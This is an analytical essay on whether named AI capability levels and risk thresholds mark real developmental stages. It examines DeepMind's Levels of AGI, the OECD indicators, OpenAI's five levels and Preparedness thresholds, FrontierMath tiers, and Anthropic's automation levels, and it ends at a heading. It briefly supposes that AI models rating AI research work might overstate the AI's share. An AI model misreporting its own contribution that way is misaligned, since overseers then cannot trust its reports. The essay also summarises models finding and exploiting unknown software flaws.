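# Do Capability Levels in AI Evaluation Mark Real Stages of Development?

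## What it means to say that a system has reached a level

AI developers and evaluators often describe progress in terms of named levels. A level, or tier, is a grade in a published scheme that people give to AI systems or to the tests they run on them. Examples include "Competent AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), "Critical" cyber capability, and "Tier 4" of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Companies use such levels to make release decisions, and forecasters predict when systems will reach them. It is less clear whether the levels are stages of development in the way that caterpillar and butterfly are.

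In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI says it believes its new model, Astra, meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

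OpenAI bases the claim on benchmark scores and on expert-led attempts against a hardened browser and operating system, but the claim goes well beyond those results and could be wrong even if they are all correct. The word "many" extends it to systems that nobody tested. The claim also describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", which may differ from the tools and access in any particular test. The label places Astra above "High", the level at which OpenAI had treated an earlier model in February, as if both models belonged on a single scale. It also commits the company to stronger safeguards.

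### Capabilities and how people test for them

A capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, which may differ from what it usually does. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define this "can" by adapting a long-standing philosophical analysis of human abilities, in which a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. For a model to have a capability, there must be some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across many test questions, whenever aiming at the task best explains its output. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience and do not claim that models have intentions.

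The condition is meant to exclude lucky successes. Suppose a user orders a chatbot to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin's test is to vary the question. A model that is adding changes its answer when 24 replaces 23, and keeps it when "the sum of" replaces "plus". High scores on real benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model, whose high scores on standard tests of logical inference came largely from three crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers built to defeat the shortcuts. Similarly, GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset used to test causal reasoning.

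*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a statistical definition instead. A capability is present when the average score $m$, over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$, stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

These definitions can conflict. A model that fails under nearly every prompt but succeeds reliably under one careful arrangement has the capability by Harding and Sharadin's standard, but may well miss the baseline on average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls abilities latent, as opposed to absent, if prompting or steering can bring them out without further training. Somebody also has to choose $\tau$, so on this definition the notion of a capability already includes a cut-off before anyone draws up a scheme of levels.

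An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. A benchmark is a standardised test whose scores allow comparison between models and over time. Both definitions follow *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the large AI developers. Several steps lie between the ability being tested and the final score, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two that people tend to confuse. The criterion is the quality that makes an answer good, such as correctness or coherence, and the metric is the formula that turns that quality into a score. Someone who confuses them can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. The name of a level is one step further from the ability than the metric is.

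Success also varies from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. Such a system has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Which figure is the right measure of whether it can do the task depends on the use. The 42% matters to a customer who needs a correct refund every time, and the 98% to an attacker who needs only one success in three tries.

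Elicitation means bringing out a system's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or more computing power. The Frontier Model Forum recommends extensive elicitation when testing for dangerous capabilities, including tests on versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because a determined adversary would also put in the effort. It concedes that a model can fail an assessment with today's tools and pass it with tools that appear later, although the model itself has not changed.

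The harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test. Anthropic states that anyone who evaluates an "agent" (a model that acts over many steps) is evaluating the harness and the model together. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as only the core mathematical function, which takes in a list of tokens (word fragments) and gives a score to each possible next one. They treat everything else as background conditions. Under this definition, "the system has reached level X" can be true of a model in one harness and false of the same model in another, so a claim that leaves out the harness is incomplete.

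### Three things that people call levels

FrontierMath's tiers are grades of task difficulty, so no system is a Tier 4 system. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tier 4 has had 43 questions since a revision in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, within a limit of a million tokens per problem.

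"Reached Tier 4" could therefore mean that a model solved one of these problems, or half, or nearly all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier post about the original set of 50, reported a new record of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. That is about six of the 48 problems in the test, one more than the nearest rival solved. Later models have scored much higher. GPT-5 Pro had solved some Tier 4 problems, but a score of 13% is not enough to determine whether it had reached the tier. The problems in the tier can also change. In the June revision, Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and removed 7, so percentages from before and after the revision come from somewhat different tests.

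Other schemes, such as the one that uses the label "Competent AGI", grade the general ability of a whole system. If such a scheme had a Tier 4, reaching it would mean that the system's combined abilities across many kinds of work met the standard for that tier. Research-level mathematics alone would not be enough. Unlike a set of mathematics problems, the scheme would need a rule for combining strengths and weaknesses into one grade.

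Critical belongs to a third kind, the capability threshold, which is a described ability that obliges a developer to apply specified safeguards once a model has it. Here "reached Tier 4" would mean that the developer had judged its model to have that ability and had taken on the resulting obligations. Test scores inform this judgement but don't determine it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, drawing conclusions about risk from evaluation results takes expert judgement. The Forum acknowledges that its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to warrant more safeguards.

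A threshold can also have effects before anyone says that a model has reached it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it had not classified Astra but could not rule out the Critical level. It still paused activities involving the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. This makes sense for a threshold, where missing a dangerous ability could cause serious harm, but evaluators would not report a mathematics score as a level they could not rule out.

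### Scales, and what a stage would need

How much we can infer from a level's number or name depends on the type of scale behind it. The standard vocabulary for types of scale comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined measurement broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by the operations they rest on.

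On a nominal scale the numerals are only names, like the numbers on football players' shirts. An ordinal scale adds order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of his later work, lists street numbers as an example: number 40 comes after number 20, and the figures alone do not tell a visitor how long the walk is. On an interval scale equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing, as with temperature in Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. (The zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.)

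Stevens distinguished types of scale by asking which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before. FrontierMath's four tiers could be renumbered 1, 5, 6 and 40 without becoming less useful, but Tier 1 and Tier 4 could not swap numbers. The tiers are thus ordinal at most, and "one tier higher" has no fixed size. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, and this applies to averaging a system's levels across domains. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his typology as a guide for designing statistical software. This section relies only on the difference between an order and an order with equal steps, which does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

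Levels can be ordered without being stages of development. Stevens's examples of ordinal scales include grades of leather, but a hide does not develop from one grade to the next. Here, a level counts as a stage only if it meets four conditions, which resemble those that psychologists have long debated in the study of children.

The level must have a definite rule for membership. Anthropic advises that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict on a single test task, and a level needs at least as much agreement. The rule is not definite if competent assessors with the same evidence disagree about whether a system belongs and the wording gives them no way to settle it. The word "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical could easily cause such disagreements.

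A level must also have a fixed place in an order in which the higher level includes the lower. Stevens's scale types have this property, since an interval scale requires every operation that an ordinal scale requires, plus one more. An AI system that passes the tests for a higher level but fails those for a lower one is evidence against such an order, provided the reversal persists across many similar items and under good elicitation. A single odd failure proves little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can miss one item because of ambiguous wording, a fault in reading its answer or an accident of text generation, and treats only a stable pattern across similar items as a matter of capability.

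Internal unity requires that the abilities within a level belong together, so that a system with some of them can be expected to have the rest. Evidence against it would be systems that regularly have one of the abilities without the others, or training that improves one and leaves the others unchanged. A level can have a definite rule and still lack internal unity. For example, a model can qualify as Critical either by finding unknown flaws across many systems or by running a complete attack, so two models could both qualify even if neither could do what the other does.

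Finally, there must be a real break from the level below, meaning that something changes more at the boundary than on either side of it. Strong evidence against a break would be a closely spaced series of models, or of saved versions of one model in training, that improves at the same pace before, at and after the boundary. The boundary could then be drawn slightly higher or lower with equal justification. Comparing only two models cannot settle the question, because if they are far enough apart, the difference between them will look like a sudden change even when improvement is gradual.

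There are three main views of what capability levels are. On the first, at least some levels mark real changes in what AI systems can do. On the second, abilities cannot be ranked on a single scale, so no single level can measure a system's overall progress. On the third, levels are agreed cut-offs on a continuous scale.

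## How evaluators define levels of general ability and tiers of difficulty

Google DeepMind, the OECD, OpenAI and Anthropic have each used a scale for AI that ends at Level 5, but the top level means something different on each. At Google DeepMind's Level 5, a general system outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. At the OECD's Level 5, AI matches people in a single domain, such as vision. OpenAI's Level 5 is an AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and Anthropic's is a piece of research that AI carries out with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's FrontierMath sorts problems into four tiers of difficulty. To interpret a level, a reader has to know what the scheme grades, where its cut-offs come from and who applies them.

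### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) introduced the label "Competent AGI" in *Position: Levels of AGI*, which first appeared in 2023 and was revised in September 2025. They wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a series of steps, and cited the levels of driving automation as a precedent.

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The next three levels require a system to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("Competent"), the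 90th ("Expert") and the 99th ("Exceptional"). A system at Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone. Among narrow systems, the chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is at Level 5.

Morris and colleagues place the language models of September 2023 as an example. They judged that models such as ChatGPT were Competent at some tasks, including short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system's rating is the minimum performance it reaches over most tasks, so these models were "Emerging AGI". One can write the rule as a formula. If $\ell_i$ is the level a system reaches on task $i$ out of $n$ tasks, and $q$ is the share of tasks that counts as "most", then its overall level is

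$$L^{*} = \max\left\{L : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i \ge L] \ge q\right\}$$

In words, $L^{*}$ is the highest level that the system reaches or exceeds on at least a share $q$ of the tasks.

The paper gives no value for $q$, and the choice can change a system's level. A system that is Expert at 40 tasks out of 100, Competent at 30 and Emerging at 30 is Competent or better at 70. It is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging AGI if "most" means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and call it an open research question. Elsewhere they write that a system can pass by completing "the majority" of a suitable benchmark. They also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read literally, this would disqualify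 some systems for a few failures even though they complete the majority of the benchmark.

The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. A system that is weak at mathematics will rate lower if the list divides mathematics into twenty tasks and treats essay writing as one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standardised benchmark. They do not propose one, but they say it should include tasks such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and that testers should keep adding tasks. They leave open whether a system must pass any particular task to count as general. Until such a benchmark exists, placements are expert estimates, and they describe their own as approximate. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the placements from 2023, so the grid does not assess current models.

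The term "skilled adults" is just as open to interpretation. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they judge English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. This doesn't settle how much skill a person needs to be included. Suppose 100 adults can play chess, and the 20 who belong to clubs are all better than the other 80. A program whose strength falls between the two groups is Competent if compared with everyone who can play, because it outperforms 80% of them, but it outperforms nobody if compared only with club players.

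The paper applies this rule inconsistently. It estimates that DALL-E 2, an image generator, is an Expert narrow system because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing, so this is a much easier comparison than the rule calls for. The paper also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the 50th percentile will rise as the tools improve, and a system could lose its level without getting worse.

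An employer's standard may be stricter than one based on a sample of everyone with the relevant skill. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This result does not show which percentile of skilled adults the models would reach, because one research organisation's employees are not a representative sample.

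A system that reaches one level also meets the requirements of the levels below it. Anyone who outperforms 90% of a group also outperforms 50% of it, so an Expert at a task is also Competent at it. The same holds for the overall rating if the tasks and the value of $q$ stay fixed. But this order follows from arithmetic and doesn't show the sequence in which systems acquire particular abilities. Morris and colleagues treat that sequence as a separate matter that affects safety. For instance, a system that gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

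"Levels of AGI" also rates autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI through "Tool", "Consultant", "Collaborator" and "Expert" to "Agent". This scale describes how a person and a system share the work. At the Consultant level, the AI does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, while at the Expert level the AI drives the interaction and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task. Greater capability makes more autonomous arrangements possible, but people don't have to adopt them. The owner of a fully self-driving car might still turn the automation off to teach someone to drive. The shared vocabulary can cause confusion because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy.

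### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rates AI on nine separate scales in its AI Capability Indicators and gives no overall grade. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, which range from handling problems that AI solved long ago to matching all aspects of the corresponding human ability.

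The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, which 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. The OECD makes a stronger claim about its levels than Morris and colleagues make about theirs. It states that the OECD levels are in order of difficulty and marked by "clear qualitative differences, not just gradual improvements". Ideally, the OECD would support each scale with formal tests for both people and AI systems, but many areas have no such tests, so experts fill the gaps with their own judgement, especially at the higher levels.

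According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, AI reaches a level only if it consistently and reliably has "most aspects" of that level's description. For language, the Level 3 description includes advanced logical and social reasoning. The experts found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were on the threshold between Levels 2 and 3. The models lacked well-formed analytical reasoning, tended to hallucinate (present false information as fact) and could not learn dynamically. The OECD still judged them to be at Level 3 because they had most of the other abilities in the description.

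Whether that rating was right depends on which of the OECD's statements one applies. In its account of the method, the OECD also writes that AI at a given level can reliably simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level. Under this stricter rule, language models with the gaps the experts identified would seem to remain at Level 2. The OECD's language scale combines six dimensions: meaning, the form of language (such as speech or text), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. The models' weaknesses were mainly in the last two. A reader who sees only the rating of 3 would know that a system meets most of the level's description, but wouldn't know that it falls short in reasoning.

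The ratings also describe the state of the art in a field, which may be spread over several very different systems. The OECD rated AI at Level 3 for creativity, citing the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example, although it considered language models typical Level 2 systems. In social interaction, the language model GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at Level 2. GPT-4o had strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO had a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but was much worse at solving problems. This is evidence against internal unity at that level, because the two systems share a grade but have largely different abilities.

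All nine ratings on the OECD's scales were either 2 or 3. The OECD attributes this to how it built the scales, rather than to equal progress in every domain. Its experts put abilities that AI already had at the lower levels and abilities it still lacked at the upper ones, so the levels partly reflect what AI could do when the experts wrote the descriptions.

The same level number also doesn't imply the same difficulty across domains. On the knowledge scale, systems stop hallucinating only at Level 5. Critical thinking appears only at Level 5 on the language scale, while the metacognition scale requires systems to evaluate knowledge critically at Level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these expectations in a later version. It calls the current scales a beta, and all the ratings date from November 2024, before many current models existed.

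### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scheme is much less detailed. The news site PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes the levels from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced. Level 1 is "Chatbots", AI with conversational language. "Reasoners" at Level 2 solve problems at a human level, "Agents" at Level 3 can take actions, "Innovators" at Level 4 can aid in invention, and "Organizations" at Level 5 can do the work of an organisation.

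PYMNTS adds that a Reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate and that an Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. These details make the levels more definite but also show that the scale has no common unit. Level 2 depends on how a system compares with educated people, Level 3 on how long it can work, Level 4 on what it helps to produce, and Level 5 on the size of the institution whose work it can do. A system could improve on one of these measures without improving on the others, which is one reason critics dispute the order.

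OpenAI treated the levels as a sequence. At a meeting, it told staff that it was at Level 1 and approaching Level 2, which implies that Level 2 comes next. The company's leaders wrote the scheme and judged the company's progress. According to Quartz, they could later change the levels in response to feedback from employees, investors and the board. At the same meeting, they showed staff a research project using GPT-4 that displayed human-like reasoning, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg. These reports don't mention a test that a system had to pass to reach a level.

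It is also unclear where AGI falls on the scale. Goldman (2024) raised the question in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, the day after Bloomberg's report. OpenAI had defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that does the work of an organisation might fit that definition, but so might one that can't run an organisation but does most individual jobs better than people. Axios, by contrast, described all five levels as levels of AGI.

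On 23 July 2024, OpenAI posted that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the levels. Astra's Critical label comes from the separate Preparedness Framework and does not imply that Astra is an Innovator or an Organization.

### FrontierMath's tiers

FrontierMath's tiers run from undergraduate to research-level problems, with cut-offs based on the stages of human education. This order is plausible for people, since a research mathematician has usually passed through the earlier stages and should be able to solve most undergraduate problems.

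The order of difficulty may be different for an AI system. A research-level problem may be hard for people because few of them have studied the field, while a language model's training data may cover it. An undergraduate problem may require little background but a long series of steps, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. Evaluators can learn whether Tier 3 is also harder than Tier 2 for models only by testing them.

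### Anthropic's automation levels

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. The estimate grades the work on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task, much as economists use O*NET, a database of American occupations, to study other jobs.

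Epoch AI divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rated how far it thought current AI automated each task, from 0 to 5, and called these ratings "quite subjective". At 0, people do not use AI for the task. At 1, AI is occasionally convenient, and at 2 it gives meaningful help with parts of the task. At 3, "Collaborates", AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4, "Leads", AI completes most of the task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement.

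Anthropic calls these ratings automation levels, or ALs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a training method helps. If she asks Claude to write the code, decides which experiments to run, and interprets a chart that Claude makes, the work is at AL3. If she asks Claude to find out whether the change helps and then reviews its report, the work is at AL4. Many cases will fall between these two. The rubric allows a person to correct the AI's course at AL4, but it does not specify how many corrections amount to the close direction of AL3.

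The boundary between AL3 and AL4 has a large effect on Anthropic's main result. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so over 64% must have been at AL3. If a more lenient rater moved a tenth of that AL3 work up to AL4, the share led by Claude would rise from 26% to more than 32% without any change in the work itself.

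Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including documents and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. These records probably cover some kinds of work more completely than others. An AI agent's work often leaves a detailed record, while a decision two researchers reach in conversation may leave little trace. The measure also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI says it split a task whenever its parts might become automated at very different times, and acknowledges that others could divide the work more finely or more coarsely.

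Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate the AI's part in a project or overlook a person's decisive correction. If newer models also give higher ratings to the same work than older ones do, the trend will look steeper than it is unless Anthropic uses the same model to rate every month.

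Even an accurate rating would not directly measure capability. The share of work at AL4 could rise because Claude improved, because Anthropic gave it better tools, or because researchers became more willing to delegate. In this respect, the automation levels resemble Google DeepMind's autonomy scale more than its performance levels. Anthropic says that its measures show how models are actually developed, whereas capability tests look only at the end result, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

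Outsiders have limited means of checking such figures. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, which can differ from the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have settled the matter.

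The table compares the five schemes.

| Scheme | What it grades | Where the cut-offs come from | Who judges | Basis for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | A system's performance and generality | Percentiles of skilled adults, over an unspecified share of tasks | The paper's authors, without a benchmark | Follows from the percentiles |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | The state of the art in each of nine domains | Descriptions running from solved problems to full human ability | Experts, with test results where these exist | The OECD claims that difficulty rises with each level |
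| OpenAI's five levels | The company's progress in AI | Short descriptions with no common unit | OpenAI's leaders | Implied by the numbering and by talk of "approaching" Level 2 |
| FrontierMath tiers | Mathematics problems | The training a person would need | Epoch AI | Difficulty for people |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Research work shared between people and AI | The amount of human direction, in Epoch AI's rubric | Anthropic's own models, using internal records | Human involvement falls with each level |

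## How developers define and declare risk thresholds

A capability threshold commits a developer to safeguards, whereas a developer can publish a new rating under any of the five schemes in the table above without changing how it trains or releases a model. Developers therefore define thresholds by the harm a model could do, and they often have to decide whether a model has reached one before the evidence is complete.

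### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

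| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
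| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, defined by either a superhuman research agent or a lasting fivefold speed-up |

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. In the second version it removed the levels "low" and "medium", saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work, though a medium rating may have told readers something about a model. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the result as two clear thresholds that map to specific commitments. OpenAI kept these two levels because they trigger action, not because it had found that models pass through two distinct phases.

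The definitions do not guarantee that a Critical model has all the abilities of a High one. In biology, a model reaches High by helping a novice with a known threat, and it can reach Critical by helping an expert with a new one. A model might give a specialist useful ideas but be unable to guide a beginner through lab work. If that model reached Critical, it would rank above High because the harm is worse, even though it lacked the ability that defines High.

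The phrase "qualitatively new" describes the threat and doesn't imply a sudden change in the model. A model that improves steadily can still come to pose a new kind of threat, just as a ladder that grows by a centimetre a day will eventually be tall enough for attackers to climb over a wall.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its policy was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, pointed out this gap and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it used the 2025 definition almost word for word. The main change was from "a tool-augmented model" to "the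 model".

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so Version 2 seems to have remained in force until at least 9 November, although OpenAI has added other documents and procedures around it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It has since proposed industry-wide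 capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### From a test score to a declaration

OpenAI begins with automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability and that it can run on every model the framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Even with thorough elicitation, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

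OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed cases. On an imperfect test, these aims conflict, because a lower indicative threshold will catch more of the models that have the ability but also flag more that lack it. Choosing the threshold therefore involves judging which mistake is worse.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a study by outside evaluators. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including evidence about how sound the tests were.

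The group advises, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them, although the company's board can reverse a decision. OpenAI therefore both makes the rating and bears the cost of the safeguards that follow from it. An outsider could compare a score with an indicative threshold if OpenAI published both, but could not repeat a holistic judgement in the same way.

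### Astra and the definition of Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the threshold, explaining that it had since gathered more evidence and run more evaluations. It did not claim that Astra itself had crossed a boundary during those 25 days.

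The announcement also does not specify which of the two parts of the definition Astra met. OpenAI joined the parts with "or", so meeting either one is enough, but Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described the safeguards as applying to models that show both abilities.

OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark in which models must build exploits from known flaws. Astra scored perfectly, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in a single browser component, all made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both hardened against attack, and turned them into working exploits.

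These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. It is less clear that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, because the announcement describes success against only two kinds of software. OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to others. This is plausible, since a model that defeats a hardened browser should be able to defeat many weaker programs. But power station control software differs from a browser, and skill with one may transfer only partly to the other.

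"Hardened" also requires judgement. The boundary between High and Critical depends partly on the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" targets, which the framework does not explain. Two experts could agree on what defences a system has and still disagree about which description fits it.

The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra needs no person "guiding each step", which is a weaker condition because a person could still guide some steps. OpenAI does not describe in the announcement how much the experts helped in the tests they led.

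There is less evidence that Astra can carry out complete attacks of a new kind. Breaking into a browser is only part of most attacks, and an attacker with a broad goal must also choose targets and plan how to reach them. OpenAI gives no example of Astra doing all of this from a broad goal. The framework lists operations that use previously unknown flaws as examples of "novel strategies", and by that standard Astra's work was novel. But if a strategy means the plan for a whole attack, the published results don't show a new one. OpenAI probably relied mainly on the wording about many systems, which its summary closely follows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release two days later, gives nearly the same summary.

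A comparison with models rated High suggests that the number of systems did not decide the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the faster Luna as High in cybersecurity. It says that Sol and Terra could find flaws and pieces of exploits but had not managed complete, autonomous attacks on hardened targets. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for security work, to find serious flaws in a browser, a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel (the core of the system).

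This is a wider range of software than the Astra announcement covers, yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High. The most likely explanation is that Astra did more of the work by itself and went further in turning flaws into working exploits. If so, the difference in ratings depended more on autonomy than on the word "many".

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, CNA reported. According to the company, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of the widely used Linux operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown.

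There are many flaws, but they come from two pieces of software, and the definition requires many systems. A great many critical systems run on Linux, but if each counted separately, a single Linux flaw might be enough to satisfy "many". The figures also describe what researchers achieved with the model, not what it can do alone.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as "a major leap in security research", but the model has the same rating as Astra because OpenAI has no level above Critical. The rating doesn't show how far either model is above the threshold, or whether the two have similar capabilities.

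### One condition or two for self-improvement

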